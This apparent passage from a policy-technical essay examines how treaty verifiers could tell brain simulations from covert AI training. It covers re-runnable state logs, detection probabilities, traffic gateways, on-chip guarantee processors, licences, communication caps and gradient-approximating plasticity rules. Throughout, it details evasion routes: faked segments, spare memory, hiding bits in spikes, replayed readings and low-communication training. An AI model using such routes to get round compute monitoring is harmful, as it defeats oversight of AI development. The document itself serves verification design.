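unexplained share of chip time = 1 − (fastest known time / declared time)

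On the same consumer card, GeNN took 29% less time than NEST GPU to simulate the microcircuit. An operator who declared NEST GPU's time but ran a program as fast as GeNN would have 29% of the declared time to spare on the card. The fastest known time for this simulation also keeps falling.

The verifier can reduce this uncertainty by timing the operator's own program on the same type of chip. The program might still contain needless work that the operator could skip when nobody was watching. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the code for unused computations and regard this as one of the harder problems in the scheme.

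Since the matrix units stay idle during the simulation, the verifier must account for memory as well as time. At 7 bytes each, 10 billion synapses occupy 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per weight, so the remaining 10 gigabytes could hold a model with about 600 million weights. One thousand such chips would have 10 terabytes free. A verifier who checked each chip separately and found it nearly full could miss this.

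### A log that a verifier can re-run

Baker and colleagues mention physics simulations as programs that a verifier could check by re-running them between saved states. A spiking simulation would work the same way:

1. Before the run, the operator declares the program, the wiring, the number format and the number of processes. The two sides generate the random seed together, so that neither can choose it.
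2. At regular intervals, the program saves the state of the network and sends the verifier a hash of it.
3. The program also records every stimulus that it receives from outside.
4. After the hashes have arrived, the verifier picks segments at random. It loads the state at the start of each one, repeats the simulation with the recorded inputs, and compares the result with the next saved state.
5. The verifier times the re-run and compares it with the chip time that the operator declared.

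The saved state must include the random number generator's state and each neuron's voltage, incoming currents, time left before it can fire again, and ring buffer of spikes still on their way. With a ring of 60 slots at 4 bytes each, the saved state comes to about 256 bytes per neuron, or 20 megabytes for the whole microcircuit. The synapses take about 2 gigabytes, but they never change, so the operator needs to save them only once. By comparison, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 84 gigabytes for every checkpoint that includes the optimizer's averages.

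At 256 bytes per neuron, a human-scale simulation would produce 22 terabytes per checkpoint, which is less than 2% of the memory the simulation would occupy.

Confidentiality may be less of a problem for simulation labs than for AI companies. Many academic simulations use public code and published wiring diagrams, and Baker and colleagues note that when the work isn't sensitive, verifiers can use simpler methods that don't protect secrets.

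### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.05 and k = 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments, not the length of the run, so checking a longer simulation takes a smaller fraction of the compute used to run it.

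What share the verifier should worry about depends on the size of the machine. If false segments freed the same share of 1,000 H100s for training at 400 trillion operations a second each, the operator could reach the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 operations in these times:

| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time to reach 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
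| 5% | 59 | 6 days |
| 1% | 299 | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 290 days |

The checks in the last row amount to about ten a day over 290 days. At the speed of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, re-running ten segments of a tenth of a simulated second each would take about half a minute, plus loading time, but the verifier would need a trusted machine as big as Fugaku.

These probabilities assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, 60 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting a 5% share of false segments.

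Innocent errors also weaken the test. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a mismatch could come from fraud, faulty checking software or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. In a simulation, a flipped bit would cause a mismatch only in the segment where it occurred, because the next segment starts from the saved state, which already includes the error. The verifier would therefore see the same result as if one segment had been faked. If the verifier excused a single mismatch in 60 checks, the probability of catching fakery in 5% of segments would fall from 95% to 81%.

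The calculation covers only training that displaced part of the simulation. An operator who ran the entire simulation and trained a model in the spare time or on idle matrix units would have no false segments.

### Whether a simulation repeats exactly

On ordinary processors, NEST can repeat a simulation bit for bit. It divides each network among a fixed number of virtual processes, each with its own random numbers. If that number, the seed and the software stay the same, the results don't depend on how the virtual processes are spread over computers. Changing the number of virtual processes gives the neurons different random numbers, so the results differ.

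GPUs make this harder, because many threads may add spikes to the same neuron's input in whatever order they finish. In the microcircuit, a neuron receives on average 1.24 spikes per step from the rest of the network. Two spikes give the same sum in either order, so rounding can differ only when there are at least three. If spikes arrive at random, about 13% of the neurons, or 10,000, receive three or more in each step.

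Each rounding difference is perhaps a millionth of a millivolt in 32-bit arithmetic, and it leaks away with the rest of the voltage unless it makes a neuron cross its threshold a step earlier or later. If a neuron's voltage typically rises by a tenth of a millivolt in the step in which it fires, about one spike in 100,000 will be close enough to the threshold for rounding to shift it. The microcircuit produces about 250,000 spikes per simulated second, so the first shifted spike should appear within half a second.

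That spike reaches thousands of other neurons and changes their voltages by far more than a rounding error. Some of them then fire at different times, and the disturbance spreads. This sensitivity makes the network's dynamics chaotic. The two runs soon differ in their individual spikes, though their average activity is the same.

More precision delays the divergence. In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller, and by the same estimate the first shifted spike would take several years of simulated time to appear. The estimate applies to simple leaky neurons. In detailed models, a small difference may grow even without a threshold to amplify it, so a verifier should measure the divergence for each simulator.

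With whole-number arithmetic, the order in which inputs are added doesn't change the sum. Even 32-bit floating-point addition is exact if every synaptic weight is a whole multiple of some small unit and no sum exceeds 2^24 units. With weights stored as 16-bit integers, at least 512 of the strongest possible inputs could arrive in one step before a sum reached that limit. SpiNNaker, which has no floating-point hardware, already calculates with whole numbers. The verifier must still use the same compiled program, because compilers can change the rounding in the neuron updates.

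An exact match leaves the operator no freedom to alter the results. When exact matching fails, the verifier can compare two saved states a few steps apart. A single spike changes a voltage by about a tenth of a millivolt, 100,000 times the rounding error, so a missing spike would still be obvious. But unless the saved states are this close together throughout the run, the work between one pair and the next goes unchecked.

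Over longer periods, the verifier can fall back on the statistical checks that neuroscientists normally apply to a network's activity. Passing them is good evidence that a simulator works properly but weak evidence that it kept the chips busy. The checks accept any run with the right general behaviour, including runs with a different seed or, as in Schöfmann and colleagues' test, less precise weights. An operator might therefore pass with a simulation that needs less computation, or even with an old recording. Tolerating a 5% error in the number of synaptic events could alone free about 5% of the chip time, enough for 10^22 operations in six days on the 1,000 H100s above.

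### Capturing the traffic

All these logs come from the operator. Several designs from 2026 let the verifier record evidence independently by intercepting network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway that all traffic into or out of a data centre must pass through. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. When the verifier later challenges a hash, the operator must produce the matching data inside a secure facility and show that the declared work explains it.

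Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's devices send, and both sides contribute to the random numbers the gateway uses. The gateway also overwrites unused packet fields and evens out packet timing, since an operator could hide messages in either.

The gateway makes it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it doesn't directly stop the training. How much harder depends on how exactly the verifier can predict the legitimate output. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the same 2026 conference, uses this as its central measure, because the better a permitted computation predicts an output, the less room remains for secret information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current methods for checking language models would leave about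 0.1 bits per token unexplained. A fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

A brain simulation's output consists largely of spikes. If the verifier checked only their statistics and each spike could carry one hidden bit, even the microcircuit on a single consumer card could leak a 14-gigabyte model in about a day and a half. The spikes could not carry hidden data if the simulation repeated exactly, because the verifier could check each one against a re-run.

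Recording the traffic inside the cluster also lets the verifier re-run one chip's share of a simulation on one trusted GPU, instead of needing a machine as large as the operator's. This works because each chip's share depends only on its own state and the spikes it receives. In a network wired like Golosio and colleagues' largest one, nearly every GPU receives nearly every spike, so the operator could store one copy of the record for all of them, about 7.4 gigabytes per simulated second.

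Recorded spikes would also keep chaos from amplifying small differences in the re-run. The verifier can feed each neuron its recorded inputs, including those from neurons on the same chip, and compare its output with the recorded spikes. A shifted spike in the re-run then affects no other neuron, because the others receive the recorded spike instead. By the estimate above, only about one spike in 100,000 should disagree. If only those spikes could carry hidden bits, the leak from the microcircuit would take nearly 400 years.

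Nobody appears to have tried this on a spiking simulation for verification. The gateway is also still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. A neuroscience laboratory could test the re-run sooner, since the test needs only a recorded simulation and a second GPU.

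## Building the check into the hardware

A classifier can be no more reliable than the readings it receives. Telemetry starts in a sensor on the chip and passes through the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software), a driver and the host computer before it reaches the verifier. The operator controls most of that route. Engineers have proposed taking this control away with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in the chip, its firmware or its enclosure that measure, report or limit how the operator uses the chip.

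### Readings that an operator can't forge

The sensor needs a direct connection to a processor that the operator can't reprogram. Current GPUs have counters for operations and memory traffic, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these counters are accessible through firmware interfaces because they are meant for debugging, not for resisting tampering.

The processor then signs each reading with a private key that never leaves it. A signature alone isn't enough, because the operator could save a month of signed readings from a genuine brain simulation and send them again while training a model. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with every request, and the processor signs everything together:

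signature = Sign(nonce, chip identity, counter, time, readings, hash of the monitoring firmware)

The nonce rules out old messages, the counter exposes missing ones, and the chip's identity keeps one chip from answering for another.

The hash is useful only if the chip runs that firmware. With secure boot, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware at start-up and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection also blocks old versions, which may have known flaws. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a physical attack can make an unprotected chip malfunction during this check and accept unsigned code. The verifier therefore also needs to know whether anyone has opened the machine.

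Authentic readings can still be ambiguous. If a spiking simulator and a chatbot produce similar telemetry, signing it won't separate them.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's design, flexHEG for short, adds two components to an AI chip. One is a guarantee processor, which monitors the chip, checks whether its work obeys an agreed rule, and issues a signed certificate, so the operator's code and data never leave the machine. The processor should be small, and all sides should be able to inspect it. Ideally, it could also repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

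A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough to verify past work. To guarantee future compliance, the enclosure must also disable the chip permanently when someone breaks in. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per chip.

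In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor can read directly. The interlock could replace the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Any delay it adds would slow a simulator far more than it would slow AI training. In the fastest run of the cortical microcircuit, four chips completed each step in about 4.4 microseconds and exchanged spikes at every step. One extra microsecond per exchange would lengthen each step by about 23%, but would hardly change a training step of 1.6 seconds.

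### Could a simulator satisfy the guarantee processor?

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to check a workload. The simplest, which they take from Shavit's accounting scheme, is to store hashes of occasional memory snapshots. This would suit a simulator for the same reasons that the log of saved states in the previous section would.

A guarantee processor could instead scan unmodified programs for patterns in power use, memory use and communication. The classifiers' uncertainty about simulators would remain, but the processor could also read the kernels, the small programs that the GPU executes. A language model running locally could examine these for signs of training. To handle false alarms, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the operator produce a small lawful program that triggers the same alarm. Neuroscientists could do this easily because the microcircuit is public.

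A compute graph lists a program's operations and the data each one reads and writes. In a static declaration, the operator supplies the whole graph in advance. Petrie and Aarne point out that this fails when the program's path depends on its data, as in language models that send each word to only some of their parts. A spiking simulator has the same problem, because the synapses it reads depend on which neurons have just fired.

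An operator could keep the graph fixed by multiplying the full connection matrix in every step, but this would be much slower, as described earlier. It might be better to declare the graph more coarsely, with "deliver this list of spikes" as one operation and a declared maximum length for the list. The cycle of update, collocate, communicate and deliver would then repeat unchanged. Petrie and Aarne suggest a library of approved operations, and someone would have to write and check the delivery operation for it.

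Dynamic declarations avoid the problem because the program reports each operation as it happens, but they can produce a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip runs about 10 kernels a second and that describing each takes a kilobyte, for a total of 10 kilobytes a second. At three kernels per step, the fastest GPU run of the microcircuit would produce about 111 megabytes a second. The kernels hardly vary, so a log that described them once and then recorded only the number of spikes in each step would need about 150 kilobytes a second.

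With a verified graph, the verifier could also run a simple test on simulations with fixed connections, checking that no operation writes to the memory that holds the synapses. Training has to change its weights, so it can't keep them in that memory. The processor would still have to confirm that the chip performed the declared operations, for example by recomputing the input to a few randomly chosen neurons.

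The last option is to allow access to the chip only through an approved software framework. Petrie and Aarne mention frameworks that forbid loops whose length depends on data, but this restriction could exclude most efficient simulators. A framework built for neuroscience would work better. Many NEST users already describe their networks by choosing neuron models and connection rules from a list, and a list without learning rules would leave few ways to do gradient-based training.

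### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne also explain how flexHEG could enforce a cap on operations without classifying the work. Each chip counts its own operations and keeps a list of the latest counts from every chip whose results could have influenced its data. It attaches this list to everything it sends, and the receiver compares it with its own list and keeps the higher count for each chip. Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting when data travels back and forth.

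The list takes about 30 bytes per chip, or 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips exchange but large compared with a batch of spikes. With one entry for each node that ran CerebroSim, the list would be 553 kilobytes, about 1,500 times as large as that simulation's average message. The scheme would have to be modified, for example by sending the list once a minute with an allowance for operations performed in between.

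Data from outside the cluster is another problem because it could contain the results of an earlier training run. Petrie and Aarne would either require an auditor to vouch for such data or delay it, perhaps by months. A delay would rule out experiments in which a simulated brain controls a robot and reacts to images from the robot's cameras. The scheme allows small amounts of unexplained data, which might be enough for a simple robot body but probably not for high-resolution video.

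### Licences for a set amount of use

A licensed chip works until it has used up an allowance, then stops until a regulator or manufacturer authorizes more. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie to scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, each controlling some essential circuitry. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

An allowance counted in chip-hours would limit simulation and training equally, but one counted in operations would let a simulator run far longer. Suppose each chip may perform 10^18 operations. A training run at 400 trillion operations a second would use that up in 42 minutes. The GeNN run of the microcircuit did so little arithmetic that its allowance would last about 290 days. Even a simulator that kept all of an H100's memory bandwidth busy, at a quarter of an operation per byte, would take two weeks to use up the allowance.

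If 16,000 chips each had this allowance, they could perform 1.6 × 10^22 operations between renewals. Reaching 10^24 would take more than 60 rounds of renewal, which a regulator could hardly miss. This seems the most promising mechanism in this section for simulations of simple neurons, because it relies on their low arithmetic rate and nobody has to recognise them. It would work less well for simulators that use the matrix units heavily, and it depends on an operation counter that the operator can't alter.

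### Caps on communication

Governments have already influenced the speed of links between chips. After the United States restricted exports to China in 2022, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 there. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), these are basically the unrestricted chips with less communication bandwidth. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training barely needs but many neural simulators use. DeepSeek nonetheless trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

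FlexHEG could impose a stricter limit by encrypting the links between chips and giving the keys only to an approved group of chips. A draft US rule, reported by Reuters and summarised in Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, has a similar aim. It could let customers buy fewer than 1,000 chips without a licence if the manufacturer monitored the chips and prevented customers from linking them. With such a limit, a laboratory could still simulate a fly on one GPU, but it could not simulate 32 areas of macaque cortex on 32 GPUs.

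Low-communication training weakens any such cap. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups only occasionally combine their changes. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, for example, can wait 500 steps between exchanges. Consider a cap of one gigabyte a second on each server, applied to the earlier examples:

| Workload | Data per server | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
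| Ordinary training, 7 billion weights | 28 gigabytes per 1.6-second step | At least 17 times slower |
| Low-communication training, same model | 28 gigabytes per 500 steps | About 3.5% slower |
| Spiking network on 1,024 GPUs, random wiring | 7.4 gigabytes per simulated second | At least 7.4 seconds per simulated second |

The simulation can't postpone its exchanges the way training can, because a spike has to arrive before its target neuron needs it. A cap could therefore hurt large simulations more than the training it was meant to prevent. The cap would still limit the size of the model being trained, since each group has to hold a complete copy. At 16 bytes per weight, a server with eight H100s has room to train about 40 billion weights.

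### A chip that simulates well and trains badly

A designer could also slow particular kinds of computation inside the chip instead of limiting communication. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) tested this idea on a software model of an Nvidia A100. Their aim was to slow a dangerous AI system without shutting down everything else. They tested language models only during inference.

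Ma and Forzani's results depend on whether the language model is reading a prompt or generating text. Shrinking the chip's L2 cache, fast memory shared by all its cores, to one-eighth of its size slowed the matrix products for reading a prompt by 80% and those for generating text by 3%. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed them by 3% and 80% respectively. Six other programs from scientific computing, format conversion and graphics mostly slowed much less. One physics program slowed when the researchers restricted a different memory that it relied on.

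Training, like reading a prompt, consists mainly of large matrix products, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too. The effect on a simulator might depend on its size. The ring buffers for a million neurons need about 240 megabytes, so they wouldn't fit even in the A100's full 40-megabyte cache. The microcircuit's buffers take up 18.5 megabytes, which fits in the full cache but not in one reduced to 5 megabytes. Slower cache responses would probably slow simulators of any size, since they constantly wait for memory.

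Large-scale training would still be possible with chips slowed to 80% below their nominal speed, since 16,000 H100s could do 10^24 operations in less than four days. Removing the matrix units would slow training more. The H100's general-purpose units can do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of the matrix units' 16-bit rate. The same 16,000 chips would then need 11 days, or about half as long with 16-bit numbers.

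To make training very slow, the designer would also have to remove most of the general-purpose arithmetic. A chip with the H100's memory and only one trillion operations a second could still handle ordinary spike delivery about as fast as that memory allows, but 16,000 of them would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. Such a chip would be good at some kinds of spiking simulation and poor at training. Simulations of detailed neurons need more arithmetic, as do simulators that run many copies of a network at once. The market would also be tiny, which would make the chip expensive.

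### Readiness in late 2026

Nvidia already offers a confidential computing feature that encrypts a workload's data and lets the chip provide signed proof, called attestation, that it is genuine and started in a known configuration. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early version that covered only a single server and was not claimed to resist sophisticated physical tampering. Nvidia has since announced a version that covers a whole rack of its Vera Rubin chips. Attestation can establish which software started, but an auditor still has to examine that software to learn whether it trains a model.

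Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company will require customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use it. A chip's location doesn't reveal its workload, so this would help find smuggled hardware but not tell a simulation from training.

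Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. These are the ratings for monitoring:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term |
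| Power monitoring | Deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development |

The rating for workload classification is generous for brain simulations. Ansari relies on the 95% accuracy figure from the MIT Supercloud recordings, which measures how well classifiers tell AI models apart, not how well they separate AI from neuroscience. The literature he reviews contains no working prototype of on-chip counting, which the licences above depend on. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide enough deployment. Ansari also counts proof of training and enforcement built into chips among the least mature mechanisms, although treaties depend on them most.

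A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some hardware checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland later wrote that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version, which both chambers still had to pass.

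The Act mainly concerns location. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a version that would require location verification on exported chips within 180 days. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further measures, including tamper prevention and workload verification, and could make them compulsory within two years after that. Even if the department chose to require workload verification, chipmakers might not have to provide it until three years after the Act became law.

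### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", a phrase that Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes with approval. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that chips already transmit data on temperature and power, so adding a location check requires little technical change. Nvidia's new requirement supports that reply, but the reply covers only location. Nobody has shown that a chip can reliably report its workload to a verifier who distrusts the chip's owner.

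Critics also fear that the checks would make chips easier to attack. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that attackers could forge the location signals or use them to find sensitive sites. The risk is greater with flexHEG, because whoever controls its enforcement functions could shut down a data centre. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the processor's design, checking random samples of the processor against it, and requiring several parties to approve any change to the rules. They also consider having three processors from different manufacturers vote on each decision, though they admit that one compromised processor might then be enough for sabotage.

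The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the location checks it favours protect privacy and don't allow the government to spy on users. FlexHEG addresses surveillance by checking the work locally and releasing only a certificate. This could matter a great deal to anyone emulating a particular person's brain, since the data might include that person's memories. The certificate protects this data only if the guarantee processor has no hidden channel, so all sides need to inspect the processor.

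Cost is harder to dismiss. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the fast links between chips about 3%. They roughly guess that developers would accept 1–2% in extra cost normally, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. Hoefer expects lawful companies to bear most of the burden while smugglers find ways around it, and Townhall warns that buyers may turn to Chinese chips instead. The Action Fund argues that American companies could export more if the government could verify where their chips went. Neuroscience laboratories buy the same GPUs, so they would also pay for the mechanisms, but they would gain little from those exports.

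## Simulations that contain learning rules

Most of the simulations discussed so far keep their connections fixed, but a real brain changes its connections as it learns. A faithful emulation of a learning brain therefore needs a plasticity rule, which determines how connection strengths change with activity. Such a rule makes some of the simplest checks unusable, such as confirming that nothing writes to the memory that holds the synapses. It also blurs the line between simulation and training, which a cap on training depends on, because some plasticity rules produce nearly the same weight changes as gradient-based training.

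### Spike timing and reward

Experiments in the 1990s showed that the timing of spikes can determine whether a synapse gets stronger or weaker. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of learning rules, describe the effect. A synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if they fire in the opposite order. The standard formula for this spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is

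Δw = A₊·e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋·e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

where Δw is the change in the synapse's weight and Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus that of the sending neuron's. A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ determine how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. If τ₊ is 20 milliseconds, spikes 10 milliseconds apart have 61% of the maximum effect, and spikes 60 milliseconds apart have 5%.

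If the cortical microcircuit used this rule and updated a synapse whenever a spike passed through it, each of its 300 million synapses would change about three times per simulated second. The 7-billion-weight language model in the earlier example rewrites every weight once every 1.6 seconds. Both programs write to their weights constantly, but the simulator's writes are scattered across memory, while the optimizer goes through its weights in order.

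STDP has no target or measure of error. It strengthens connections that seem to have helped cause a spike, whether or not the spike was useful. Three-factor rules add a signal that can represent success. Each synapse keeps an eligibility trace e, a fading record of recent activity on both sides, and changes its weight only when a broadcast signal M arrives:

Δw = η·M·e

where η sets the speed of learning. In a brain, M might be a burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward. Because the trace fades slowly, the reward can still strengthen the synapses that contributed to an action a moment earlier.

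### Deriving a plasticity rule from a gradient

*A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (Bellec, Scherr and colleagues, 2020) introduces e-prop, a three-factor rule derived from gradient descent.

Let z_j(t) be 1 if neuron j fires in time step t and 0 otherwise, and let E be the network's total error on some task. The weight W_ji of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j can affect the error only through neuron j's spikes. The gradient is therefore a sum over time steps:

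dE/dW_ji = Σ_t [dE/dz_j(t)] · e_ji(t)

The second factor, e_ji(t), describes how a small change in the weight would have affected neuron j's spike at time t, given only that neuron's own history. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a change in the weight affects the voltage through each earlier spike from neuron i, and each effect leaks away at the same rate as the voltage. If we ignore the reset after a spike, the total effect s_i follows

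s_i(t) = a·s_i(t−1) + z_i(t−1)

where a is the leak factor from the neuron's equation. The remaining step is from voltage to spike. A spike is all or nothing, so it has no useful derivative. The program substitutes a smooth function ψ_j(t), which is largest when the voltage is near the threshold. This gives

e_ji(t) = ψ_j(t)·s_i(t)

which is an eligibility trace, since it depends only on the sending neuron's recent spikes and the receiving neuron's voltage.

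The first factor, dE/dz_j(t), is harder to obtain because a spike can affect the error later by making other neurons fire. Bellec and colleagues drop these indirect effects and use only the current errors at the output neurons:

L_j(t) = Σ_k B_jk·[y_k(t) − y*_k(t)]

Here y_k is the output of neuron k, y*_k is its target, and B_jk is the strength with which that error reaches neuron j. The values of B can even be random. The program then changes the weight by

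ΔW_ji = −η·Σ_t L_j(t)·e_ji(t)

This has the same form as the reward rule, except that each neuron receives its own signal instead of one broadcast to all. A programmer could therefore turn a model of dopamine into approximate gradient descent by changing where the third factor comes from. If the output neurons smooth their input over time, the program must also smooth the trace in the same way.

Bellec and colleagues trained networks of 800 and 2,400 neurons to recognise speech sounds. The results came close to those of backpropagation through time, the standard way to train networks with loops. In another task, modelled on a rodent experiment, the network had to count cues on its left and right and later choose the side with more. The error signal was zero until the last 150 milliseconds of a 2,250-millisecond trial. The network still learned the task, but a little more slowly than with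 backpropagation.

Neuroscientists can now use e-prop, a gradient-based learning rule, in the NEST simulator, so a verifier cannot rule out gradient-based learning just because a simulation runs on NEST. Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, measured e-prop's running time on networks of up to 2 million neurons, though their hardest learning task was recognising handwritten digits encoded as spikes. In one version of the rule, every spike updates the synapse it passes through, so the weights never all change at once.

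Surrogate-gradient training uses the same smooth substitute for the derivative of a spike but keeps an ordinary backward pass. The program simulates the network, storing every neuron's state at every step, and then works backwards through the steps. For a network as large as the microcircuit, storing one 4-byte voltage per neuron for one simulated second would take about 3 gigabytes. A verifier can treat this as ordinary AI training because it includes the backward pass, optimizer update and gradient exchange.

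### Three other ways to approximate a gradient

Equilibrium propagation applies to networks whose activity settles into a stable state. Such a network has an energy U, a quantity that falls as the network settles. The program first lets the network settle on an input. It then adds a small multiple β of the error, so that the total becomes F = U + βE, and lets the network settle again with its outputs nudged slightly towards the right answer. The gradient for the weights θ is approximately

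dE/dθ ≈ (1/β)·[∂F/∂θ in the nudged state − ∂F/∂θ in the free state]

In many of these networks, each connection needs only the product of its two neurons' activities in each state, so the calculation is local.

Predictive coding comes from a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input. In the version that AI researchers train, each layer k has an activity h_k, which the program compares with a prediction f_k computed from the layer below. The energy is the sum of the squared differences:

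U = ½·Σ_k ‖ε_k‖², with ε_k = h_k − f_k(θ_k, h_{k−1})

When the program nudges the output, a difference appears in the top layer and spreads downwards as the other layers adjust. Each weight then changes in proportion to the difference at its receiving neuron and the activity at its sending neuron. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier combine the two methods in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) and note that the resulting gradients equal those of backpropagation as β approaches zero.

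Alexandre Payeur and colleagues proposed burst-dependent plasticity in 2021. In this rule, a neuron produces two kinds of event, single spikes and bursts of several spikes in quick succession. Input from below mainly determines how often events occur, while feedback from above determines what share of them are bursts. The neuron's active inputs get stronger when that share is above its recent average and weaker when it is below. With suitable feedback connections, these changes can approximate a gradient. A monitor that intercepted the traffic between chips would find only spikes, because the bursts that carry the error are part of the network's normal activity.

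### How far these rules scale

Researchers often compare learning rules on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In this table, accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first guess was right. The second row comes from Kerjan and colleagues, and the others from Al Mubasher and Awad.

| Learning rule | Accuracy | Accuracy with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
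| Forward-Forward (each layer learns from its own response to good and bad examples) | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| Equilibrium propagation in a 10-layer predictive coding network | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Weight Mirror (errors return through separate connections that also learn) | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Surrogate gradients in QKFormer, a spiking network | 85.7% | Already uses backpropagation |

STDP is much further behind. A network of 6,400 excitatory neurons trained with STDP reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, a far easier test. Simple networks trained with backpropagation reach almost 99% on it. The rules that come close to backpropagation on ImageNet all have some way of passing errors from the output to earlier layers. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matched backpropagation on ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model.

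Results on language are generally weaker. No network trained with e-prop has matched a mainstream transformer, the usual design for language models. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* reported in October 2025 that it was still unknown whether standard transformers could learn through predictive coding at all.

These methods also need more computation than backpropagation on ordinary chips. Suppose the 10-layer network takes ten rounds to settle in each of two nudged states, and each round computes predictions upwards and errors downwards. By a rough count, one training step then takes 14 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that predictive coding was slower than backpropagation on an H100 and that the gap grew with the number of layers, partly because the software couldn't update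 all the layers at once. Special hardware might remove some of this overhead, but on GPUs a cap on operations would restrict these methods more than it restricts backpropagation.

### Training with forward passes alone

Evolution strategies and other forward-only methods make random changes to the weights and measure whether the error falls. In a common version, the program picks n random directions z_j, moves the weights θ a small distance σ each way along every direction, and combines the results:

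gradient ≈ (1/n)·Σ_j {[E(θ + σz_j) − E(θ − σz_j)] / 2σ}·z_j

The expression in braces is a single number. Chips working on different directions need to exchange only these numbers, because each chip can recreate the random directions from a shared seed.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) built the random changes from pairs of thin matrices, so their program ran at up to 91% of the speed of plain inference. They trained a small language model from scratch to 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation (lower is better). The comparison favored the evolution strategy, because the transformer used basic gradient descent and the evolution strategy tried up to a million variants of its model per update.

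The estimate gets noisier as the model grows. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) gives its relative squared error as roughly the number of weights divided by the number of directions. The paper's experiments took about 80,000 GPU-hours, yet its main comparison used models with only 8.44 million weights. With 64 directions, each step takes about 256 operations per weight per token, against 6 for backpropagation. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 53,000 directions to keep the same relative error, so each step would take about 35,000 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation. Better methods might reduce this a great deal, and splitting the model into parts that learn separately did give better results in the paper. Even so, an operator who trained a large model from scratch this way would reach a cap on operations long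 before the model was any good.

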